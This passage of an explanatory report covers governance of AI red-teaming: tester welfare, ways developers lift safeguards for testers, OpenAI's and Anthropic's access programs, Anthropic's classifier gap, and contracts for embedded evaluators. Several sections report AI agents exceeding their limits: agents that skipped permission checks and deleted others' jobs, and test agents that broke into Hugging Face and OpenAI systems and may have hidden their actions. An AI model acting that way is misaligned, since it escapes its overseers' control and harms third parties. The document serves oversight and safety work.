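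A proxy can also mislead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks that stood in for work on a dangerous virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference too small to be meaningful. The written test alone would have made the models look more useful to novices than they were. Models have improved a good deal since, so the result is no assurance about current ones. But it suggests that a developer should use several kinds of proxy, including some that have people do hands-on work.

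### Whether the worst risks go untested

People who want to cause harm ignore all of these limits. It is reasonable to worry that testers will examine only what is safe to examine and leave the most serious failures for criminals to find.

The British government accepted this argument for abuse imagery. Its memorandum says that under the old law developers could not "identify when safeguards fail" or check whether a fix had worked. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that developers and public safety organizations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing". Without direct tests, much of the evidence comes after the harm. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, which the UK Government factsheet reports as an increase of 26,385 percent, implying 13 the year before. Developers can't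 use these figures to predict whether their next model will produce such videos, because the figures only count videos that offenders made and the charity found.

The British scheme has not started, so it has no results. In the meantime, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has published a protocol with the child safety organization Thorn. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes it as a set of practical steps for developers, companies that host models and others. Such precautions can lower the risk, but a developer still can't attack its own model to see whether they worked.

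The objection is weaker for nuclear weapons, where an authorized body tests the models and has helped produce a working filter. It is also weaker for biology, though tests that use proxies can err in either direction. In both cases, the prohibition limits who may run the test and where, but someone still runs it. A risk goes untested when there is a prohibition and no authorized tester. This is still the case for child abuse imagery in the United States and, until the regulations are in place, for most organizations in Britain.

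### Limits that protect the testers

Some limits protect the testers themselves. Red teamers have to think of disturbing material, ask for it and keep asking until the model produces it, whereas content moderators look at material that somebody else made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls red teamers' work "interactional labor". A tester checking for racist output, for example, may spend hours writing as a white supremacist would.

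Red teamers have reported in interviews that they experienced guilt, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger, according to Pendse and colleagues. Some also described moral injury, the shame that can follow from doing or witnessing something one believes is wrong. To explain how typing to a machine could have this effect, Pendse and colleagues point to an experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a virtual person. The volunteers knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, which were weaker when she communicated only by text.

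*AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, found that the better someone was at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about what they had made it produce. One participant preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because they could then think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". *AURA* also found that people who viewed content for longer stretches tended to rate blurring images and hiding faces as more useful. The correlations were moderate (0.34 for blurring and 0.48 for hiding faces), and they don't show that either tool prevents harm.

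Not every study has found distress. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early Anthropic project, surveyed the people who reviewed its transcripts. Most enjoyed the task, and one called the tasks "so fun". But they were reading attacks that had already happened, and they may have had reason to sound cheerful because they were answering the organization that gave them the work. The studies that found harm relied largely on interviews, which can't show how common it is. Together, all these studies suggest that the risk depends heavily on the subject and on how long someone spends with it.

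The risk to testers' mental health is serious enough to plan for. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that repeated exposure to traumatic material at work is among the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, and that content moderators have relied on this in lawsuits against their employers. Most large platforms now offer moderators mental health support and limit how much of the worst content they see. AI testers often work on short contracts without these protections.

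Rules of engagement can include similar protections at little cost. They can:

- tell testers which subjects they will meet before they agree to the work;
- let them refuse a subject without losing pay;
- limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material;
- blur images by default;
- put people who test the same subject in touch with one another.

Trust and safety professionals whom the Anthropic researchers consulted stressed the value of support from colleagues. Nondisclosure agreements can prevent testers from getting help, since a tester who is forbidden to discuss the work may be unable to tell a therapist what is wrong. The client can solve this by writing an exception for medical and psychological care into the agreement before testing starts.

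## Giving testers accounts and models with fewer safeguards

The hospital's security firm could have every signature and still lose its account on the first morning of the test. The software that screens the developer's traffic has no record of the test, so it will treat a tester's forbidden prompt like anyone else's. Someone has to change the developer's systems to reflect the written permission.

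The change a tester needs depends on which safeguard is interfering with the test. Refusal training is part of the model, so nobody can switch it off for a single customer. Classifiers are separate programs that read prompts and replies and can block either. Monitoring flags conversations for review, often after they have ended, and account enforcement acts on what the monitoring finds. The model may therefore still refuse all of a firm's requests even if the developer has promised not to suspend the firm's account.

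Testers should often leave the safeguards on. The hospital wants to know what its patients will encounter, so its testers need the filters and refusals that the assistant will have at launch. A developer that wants to know how much a model could help a determined attacker has to remove them, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. For this reason, Anthropic ran its pre-release cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with its products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. Testers can also need to lift one safeguard to test another. If the model refuses every question about a pathogen, they can't tell whether the classifier would have stopped an answer.

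### Four ways to lift a safeguard

Developers can exempt an account, switch off a classifier, provide a model trained without refusals, or run a program that gives approved users more freedom. The table lists suggested terms for each.

| Remedy | What it lifts | Whom to check | What to log | When to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempted account | Automatic suspension, and perhaps traffic limits | The named testers and their employer | Everything, with a marker that identifies the test | On the last day of the test |
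| Switched-off classifier | Blocking on one subject, such as biology | Each tester, including why they need that subject | Every prompt and reply, and what the classifier would have blocked | When the test ends or the model version changes |
| Model trained without refusals | The model's own refusals on all subjects | Each tester, and anyone else who can reach the model | Everything, in restricted storage | When the evaluation ends; testers never receive a copy of the model |
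| Vetted-access program | Some safeguards, for an approved kind of work | The organization, its staff and its purpose | Use by each account | On a fixed renewal date, or earlier if the staff or purpose changes |

The hospital's firm needs only an exempted account. Its questions about chest pain are unlikely to trigger a filter for biological weapons, but three people sending thousands of prompts, some with hidden instructions, could look like an attack.

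A developer can often leave a classifier running but stop it from blocking. The testers then get their answers, and the developer learns how many the classifier would have blocked. A model trained without refusals, like the one OpenAI has given to some of its outside experts, is riskier to hand out. It will answer questions on every subject, including those outside the test, so it is best kept on the developer's own computers.

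Testers sometimes have good reason to object to logging. A government agency testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons can't let the developer read its questions, and a researcher who is critical of a company may not want its staff following the work. In those cases the agency or a trusted third party can keep the log. Someone still needs to keep a full record, because it may be the only way to find out later whether a tester misused the access.

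In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described a plan to vary its safeguards for partners in cases such as safety testing. It would vet each partner for overall trustworthiness and for whether the proposed use was beneficial. This vetting, if carried out, would compensate for the weaker safeguards.

### OpenAI's program for cyber defense

A firm that wants a model's help planning attacks on a client's system can apply to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a program for people who do defensive security work. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 with an automated identity check and has since added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported.

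In June 2026 the program had two levels above ordinary access. At the first, approved users used GPT-5.5 with safeguards adjusted to interfere less with tasks such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. The second gave access to a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for work such as red teaming and penetration testing, where testers may have to prove that an attacker could exploit a weakness. The second level required stronger verification, and neither approval for the first level nor a commercial contract guaranteed access.

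Individuals and organizations can apply. Organizations describe the work they want to do, and the person applying must show a government-issued ID. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor probably favors a company that protects millions of people over a researcher with one small project.

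Vetting can also turn away people it should admit. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher at a large company reported passing the identity check and then being told the account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. The researcher suspected a bug and said a similar Anthropic program had accepted them instantly. This is one person's account, but it shows why access programs need an appeals process as much as safe harbors do.

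Approved users may test systems they own, operate, or have explicit authorization to test. OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse includes otherwise acceptable work done "in excess of granted authorization". If one of the hospital's testers used the model to move from the test copy of the appointments system into the live one, they would therefore be breaking OpenAI's rules as well as the hospital's.

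The program's rules are less clear for a firm that tests other people's systems. OpenAI allows tests of a system the user doesn't own if the owner has agreed, but it also wants the approved workspace reserved for internal security work and forbids extending access to customers. The hospital's firm could probably use its access to test the assistant, but couldn't let the hospital's staff log in. The firm should describe its client work in the application and get OpenAI's answer in writing.

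OpenAI's legal terms for organizations, as of August 2026, limit access to approved accounts, keys and individual users. Only staff who need access may have it, and the organization is responsible for everything done with its credentials. It must report suspected misuse immediately and tell OpenAI if the information in its application changes. If its credentials are used in breach of the terms and a third party suffers a loss, the organization must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual cap on the organization's liability doesn't apply. A small testing firm has good reason to review that clause with a lawyer.

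False information in the application is a material breach. Even without finding a breach, OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. A separate tier for governments is limited to defensive work on an approved government mission, and contractors may use it only for that mission.

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard, and it doesn't include zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no record of a customer's prompts. The company will therefore normally have records to examine if it suspects misuse. But the terms set no expiry date for approval, so a firm approved for one project keeps its access after the project ends unless the firm gives it up or OpenAI withdraws it.

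### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic began releasing the same model under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 is available to anyone and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has a lower level of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published on September 1, describes the same division.

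The hospital's firm would have no reason to use Mythos to test the assistant's medical advice, because patients would never use that version. Mythos would be more useful for finding weaknesses in the app's code.

The two names help readers interpret test results. If a report says Mythos answered a question about a virus, readers know that some of the public version's safeguards were not in place. Anthropic is not known to have published rules for Mythos users as detailed as OpenAI's, or a list of grounds for removing a user. A firm that wants Mythos should ask what would end its access, how much notice it would get, and whether it could keep its test records.

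### Eleven months without classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that a very large group of people had been using its models without an important safeguard, although nobody is known to have decided that they should. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, workers hired through outside vendors talk to models and judge their answers to help the company train them. In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set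 of answers.

The cause was a flag attached to the traffic, a setting Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything. It also turned off logging, so the exchanges never reached reviewers. The raw transcripts survived, but staff could find a problem only by searching them afterward.

Anthropic had left vendors to vet these workers. It says many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the attackers it worries about. Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 a vendor could probably have hired such a person, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough.

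Anthropic seems to have granted the exemption to its own staff, since the flag existed for internal use. For the vendors' workers, the exemption was assumed. They were outsiders whom Anthropic had not vetted, but their traffic carried a label that meant "internal", and the systems treated it that way. Some of these workers were hired to attack the models and may have needed the classifiers off, but those doing ordinary work, such as comparing two answers to a cooking question, did not.

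Anthropic then lost track of the gap. It published a risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The missing logs made the gap easier to overlook, because staff who reviewed logged conversations for misuse would never have seen the platforms' traffic.

### What the review found

Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges.

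| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers the gap very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

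That conclusion is probably right, but the review is weakest on the transcripts that matter most, those from red-teaming. According to Anthropic, a red-teaming job was a likely way for someone with bad intentions to get access. That person's questions about pathogens would have looked like part of the job and ended up among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read 30. They found no misuse in those 30, but at the 95 percent confidence level, that result is compatible with misuse in up to about 9 percent of all 378, or some 35 transcripts. There is no sign that any such transcripts exist, but reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with screening 133 million exchanges.

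The argument from short conversations is also open to challenge. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's disclosures, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that somebody trying to make a weapon may be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single answer could help a great deal. Mowshowitz nevertheless accepts Anthropic's overall rating of the biological risk as low but not negligible.

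Anthropic's February report rated the risk from its models as very low, and the company has since corrected that rating to low. It also concluded that the discovery meant "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and said it was publishing the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap.

Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that someone who claims to have beaten a model's classifiers may have found a route where they weren't running. The same risk report describes a smaller case in which an exemption also passed to users whom nobody had considered when it was set up. An Anthropic employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents, on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Because of instructions left over from earlier work, the new agents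 skipped the usual permission checks and also ran unmonitored. Staff noticed only when the agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

### Access through a vendor's contractors

The risk report also describes a case of unauthorized access. In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip and confirmed that a few contractors at its data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable.

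According to The Next Web, this route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview running without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not take the model's weights or reach customer data or the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the purpose was unlikely to be a biological weapon, and would worry more that someone had collected the model's answers to train a copy.

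Vetting an organization offers little protection if anyone who holds the key can use it. The contractors had a legitimate relationship with Anthropic through their employers, but it covered other work and other models. Anthropic responded quickly once it received the tip, but for several weeks before that, no check inside the company is known to have detected that people were using models unrelated to their assignments. OpenAI's rule that customers must report suspected misuse also works only if somebody notices the misuse.

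### Keeping an exemption from outliving its purpose

The developer in the hospital example can put the exemption on a short form of its own, separate from the scope document.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holders | The firm's 3 named testers, each with a separate login and key |
| Safeguard lifted | Automatic suspension of the test account; filters, refusals and logging stay on |
| Reason | The test described in the signed scope document |
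| Approved by | A named manager at the developer, with a deputy |
| Expiry | February 5, 2027, at 5 p.m., automatically; any extension needs a new signature |
| Usage review | January 29 and February 8, by someone at the developer who did not approve the exemption |

Requiring account holders to be named makes someone consider who they are. No manager could have approved 50,000 vendor workers by name without asking why so many people needed the biological classifiers off. Separate logins also let the developer remove a tester who leaves the firm without cutting off the other two. If a program is so large that individual approval would take too long, the developer can name a responsible person at each vendor and require a list of workers, but it then has to check that the vendor's screening is good enough.

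An expiry date means that access continues only if someone decides to renew it. If Anthropic's flag had lapsed after 90 days, someone would have had to renew it in August 2025. That person might have renewed it without reviewing it, particularly if they were afraid of breaking a system that thousands of people used. A renewal form should therefore ask for the current number of users and the reason each group needs the exemption. The developer should also warn testers a few days before access expires, so that an evaluation doesn't fail halfway through.

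The usage review compares what the holders did with what they were allowed to do. For the hospital's test, the reviewer would look for more than 6,000 prompts, activity outside working hours, or questions unrelated to medical advice or patient records. Even a count of exempted exchanges, without their content, would have shown Anthropic that its "internal" traffic included millions of conversations from outside the company.

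A review can only cover exemptions that somebody has recorded, and Anthropic's gap was in traffic that nobody had listed as exempt. To look for such gaps, the developer can set the classifier to block a harmless test phrase, then send that phrase through every kind of account and platform it runs. If the phrase gets through where no exemption is on file, the classifier isn't working there. The hospital's firm can run a similar, smaller check. With the developer's agreement, one of its testers should try to log in after 5 p.m. on February 5 and tell the developer at once if the account still works.

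## Agreeing terms with external evaluators

The hospital's security firm reports to the client that hired it, and the client can keep the findings to itself. An external evaluator of a leading AI developer usually wants to publish, and it may need access to confidential systems to produce findings worth publishing. The two sides therefore have to agree on publication and confidentiality as well as scope and access. The developer has the stronger negotiating position because it can usually turn a particular evaluator away.

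*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) works through the terms to agree before evaluators move into a developer's offices. Most of its authors belong to GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They favor embedded assessments, and the people they thank for comments include Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research. Only two embedded assessments had taken place when they wrote in September 2026, so they borrow many of their compromises from bank supervision, nuclear inspection and financial auditing.

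| Term | What the evaluator wants | What the developer wants | Usual compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything relevant, including things nobody thought to list | A predictable workload, and few outsiders near sensitive systems | The access that employees doing similar work have, plus a procedure for requesting more |
| Information handling | Notes and evidence it can check again later | No secrets leaving the building | Wide reading on company laptops, with strict limits on copies |
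| Independence | Control over its own conclusions | Competent evaluators who won't take what they learn to a competitor | Disclosure of conflicts, no payment that depends on the result, and a waiting period before some job changes |
| Legal protection | No lawsuit over agreed work | The right to sue over anything else | A safe harbor for work within the scope |
| Publication | A detailed public report | No published secrets, and time to respond | The evaluator writes the report; the developer corrects errors and redacts sensitive information |

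### Access rights

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models over an internet connection, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A developer may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognize an evaluation and behave differently. Apollo is itself an external evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

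Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have access to computer systems, staff and documents, so they can check each against the others. For example, a written policy may require someone to review every alert within an hour, while the person who handles alerts at night knows this rarely happens. But people may choose their words more carefully with an evaluator in the room, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the evaluator can't see.

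Neither side can list in advance all the information an evaluator will need. An evaluator who finds something odd in the second week may need a log that the agreement doesn't mention, and the developer can't plan its security work around requests it hasn't received. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer grant requests for relevant information by default and explain any refusal. Otherwise, evaluators would have to prove that they need documents they have never seen.

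Time on site is also a form of access. A fixed period is easy to plan for but may end before important questions are answered. The parties can instead let the work run until the evaluator has finished an agreed set of tests, up to a maximum length. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because developers change their internal systems so often that findings soon go out of date. They compare this to US banking, where a federal regulator keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

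If the developer decides each time whether to hold a review, it may invite evaluators mainly when it expects a good result. A regular schedule removes that choice, though it also gives staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits would solve both problems, but they are hard to arrange when each visitor needs vetting, a company laptop and supervision.

### Information handling

Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer for the developer than remote work, even though evaluators in the developer's office will learn things by accident, such as by overhearing engineers. A remote evaluator needs passwords or keys that someone could steal, and may keep sensitive files on a network the developer doesn't control. On site, the developer can issue the laptops, log what evaluators open and cut off access immediately.

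Other fields have detailed rules for giving outsiders access to confidential material. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems. In patent cases in one US federal court, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers, take no copies away, and log every inspection.

Under these rules, the evaluator can't recheck the evidence after leaving or use it to answer a critic. If the developer also controls the evaluator's notes, readers may doubt that the report is independent. One solution is to leave the notes with a third party that neither side controls.

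Confidentiality can restrict even what the evaluator's own staff see. After its first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, METR gave Anthropic the full 26-page report but showed only some of its own staff a redacted version. Colleagues who might have caught a mistake therefore had less information than Anthropic did.

### Independence

Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free use of a developer's models to carry them out.

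An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to the companies it evaluates. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the job under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

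The last objection is the strongest. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas METR can stay only as long as Anthropic allows it. The objection about social ties is harder to act on, because few people understand these systems and many of them have worked with or befriended someone at a developer. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with such connections would be impractical. They prefer disclosure, rotation of staff where an evaluator has enough people, and regular review of the findings by colleagues who don't work at the developer.

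One option is a waiting period before an evaluator may join the developer or one of its competitors. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for evaluators would reduce the temptation to please a future employer and protect the developer's secrets. It would also make evaluators harder to recruit, since AI companies are an obvious next employer for people with their skills.

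### Legal protection

A safe harbor in an evaluation contract can be more precise than one on a public web page. The developer knows who the evaluators are and has agreed to their methods, so it has less room to dispute their good faith later. Charnock and colleagues would protect both the testing and the reporting of findings through the agreed process. If only the testing were protected, an evaluator could still be penalized for reporting embarrassing results.

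Developers also worry that a court may order them to hand over what an evaluator has written. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Inviting evaluators creates documents of this kind, so as long as assessments are voluntary, more open companies take on greater legal risk.

Contracts usually address legal demands for information by requiring the evaluator to tell the developer, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock and colleagues add that the contract should preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluators have, so that a nondisclosure agreement can't be read as a ban on reporting a serious danger to the authorities.

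### Publication and redaction

An agreement can provide for no public statement, a notice that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence. A bare notice can do harm, because readers may assume that a company passed the review simply because it allowed one. Charnock and colleagues also describe an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings after seeing them, as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would probably block the reports the public most needed.

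Developers' control over what evaluators publish has varied. METR (2026) needed OpenAI's usual approval for its June post on an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and disclosed this in a note on independence at the top of the post. But METR did not need approval from any of the four participating developers for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*. Some supporting context was still removed from that report, and METR did not mark every removal.

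A redaction right is narrower than a right of approval because it lets the developer remove information but not rewrite a conclusion. But if the developer removes enough evidence, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. The evaluator therefore needs the right to tell readers that the developer redacted material and whether the redactions mattered.

Evaluators can also show how a developer's response changed their work. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of part of an Anthropic risk report and an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. Each had an appendix describing the differences.

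Developers often want time to fix a problem before it becomes public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI included this among seven principles for outside assessors that it published in September. Charnock and colleagues propose a time limit on the developer's review, similar to the fixed disclosure periods in some bug bounties.

### The main engagements compared

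The table covers the embedded assessments that METR and others have carried out or agreed to. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Goodfire analyzes how models work internally, and Transluce builds tools for examining their behavior.

| Engagement | People | Time | Payment | Scope | What the developer can redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
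| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | None, under METR's standard policy | Part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, agreed for this one review | Sensitive information |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 3 | 6 days, after a plan for 2 | None, but about $400,000 in free model use | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI chose the dates | Anything non-public, except a general description of scope and terms |
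| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | Ongoing | None, under METR's standard policy | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Narrow categories defined beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | Depends on the agreement | Whether models subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
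| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | No known figure | No known end date | Depends on the agreement | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | No known figure | No known end date | None, under METR's standard policy | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets priorities within it | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | No known figure | 6 weeks | Depends on the agreement | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Confidential information |

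In the March pilot, the smallest of these, METR sent one staff member to attack a subset of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. It was a one-off with only a tentative plan for a follow-up, which made it easy to set up but committed Anthropic to nothing afterwards.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

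The parties reached agreement on July 29, and the three investigators started work at OpenAI that evening. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, under contract to METR. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who are already embedded when something goes wrong can skip this stage, because the contract is in place and they know the systems.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, so METR influenced what it was asked to do.

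The agreement, however, excluded three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done but could say much less about whether it would happen again.

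OpenAI chose the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure between July 13 and 19, and the investigators received no transcripts of that activity. The break-in also affected their evidence about the earlier period, because OpenAI copied the agents' messages on July 20, after the agents had gained enough access to alter or delete them. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have made important changes, but could not check.

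#### How two days became six

The original plan allowed two days on site. In its first report to OpenAI, METR questioned how the company had put together the data, and OpenAI invited the team back on August 5 and 6 to settle those questions. In its second report, METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team again on August 15 and 16.

METR revised its report substantially after each extra visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found through a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. An evaluator that records the gaps in its evidence gives the developer a reason to fill them, although the original plan did not oblige OpenAI to do so.

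The team still could not run the model mainly responsible for the incident, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from accessing. The team had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems itself, although it interviewed nine researchers at some length.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze transcripts, because three people could not read more than a thousand very long ones in six days. OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers interfered with this work until OpenAI exempted the team from them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but warned that it could not rule them out. The contract could have reduced this problem by letting the team use another company's model on site.

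#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR stated at the front of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

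OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Those changes are harder for readers to judge than redactions because the text doesn't mark them.

#### The case against the terms, and METR's reply

Critics called the team far too small and the questions far too narrow. Some argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite METR back. Charnock and colleagues, who view the exercise much more favorably, agree that limited access and capacity constrained it.

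METR explained in a footnote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that it did not want to discourage developers from sharing information about serious incidents. It acknowledged that these considerations had influenced its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims.

That admission supports the critics on one point, since readers can't tell which sentences METR softened. A financial auditor who admitted to the same thing would be in trouble. But the critics' argument is weaker as a reason to refuse the work. If METR had turned down the terms, the public might have had only OpenAI's own report on the incident, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. A better contract would have kept OpenAI's right to protect secrets but limited its other comments to factual errors.

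### METR's employee-like access at Anthropic

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators ongoing access, and in October six METR staff received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

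Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in categories defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend, and much better for the evaluator than those METR had accepted at OpenAI. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

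METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from this report, which is broader than the categories in the October announcement. The two sets of terms may come from separate agreements, but a reader who knew only the announcement would have expected fewer redactions.

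METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, including its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

This is a serious reason, because a report on how to speed up AI research could help competitors do it. Redacting such material also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR used the rights it had by disclosing the redactions at the start of the report and including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content.

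The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what it meant. Another expert might interpret the same material differently, but outside experts can't see it. A second evaluator could help by reading the full version under the same confidentiality terms and saying publicly whether it agreed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the October arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

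### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement sets out common protocols on matters such as scoping, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo posted for its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to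 explain its conditions and limits as an essential part of the deal.

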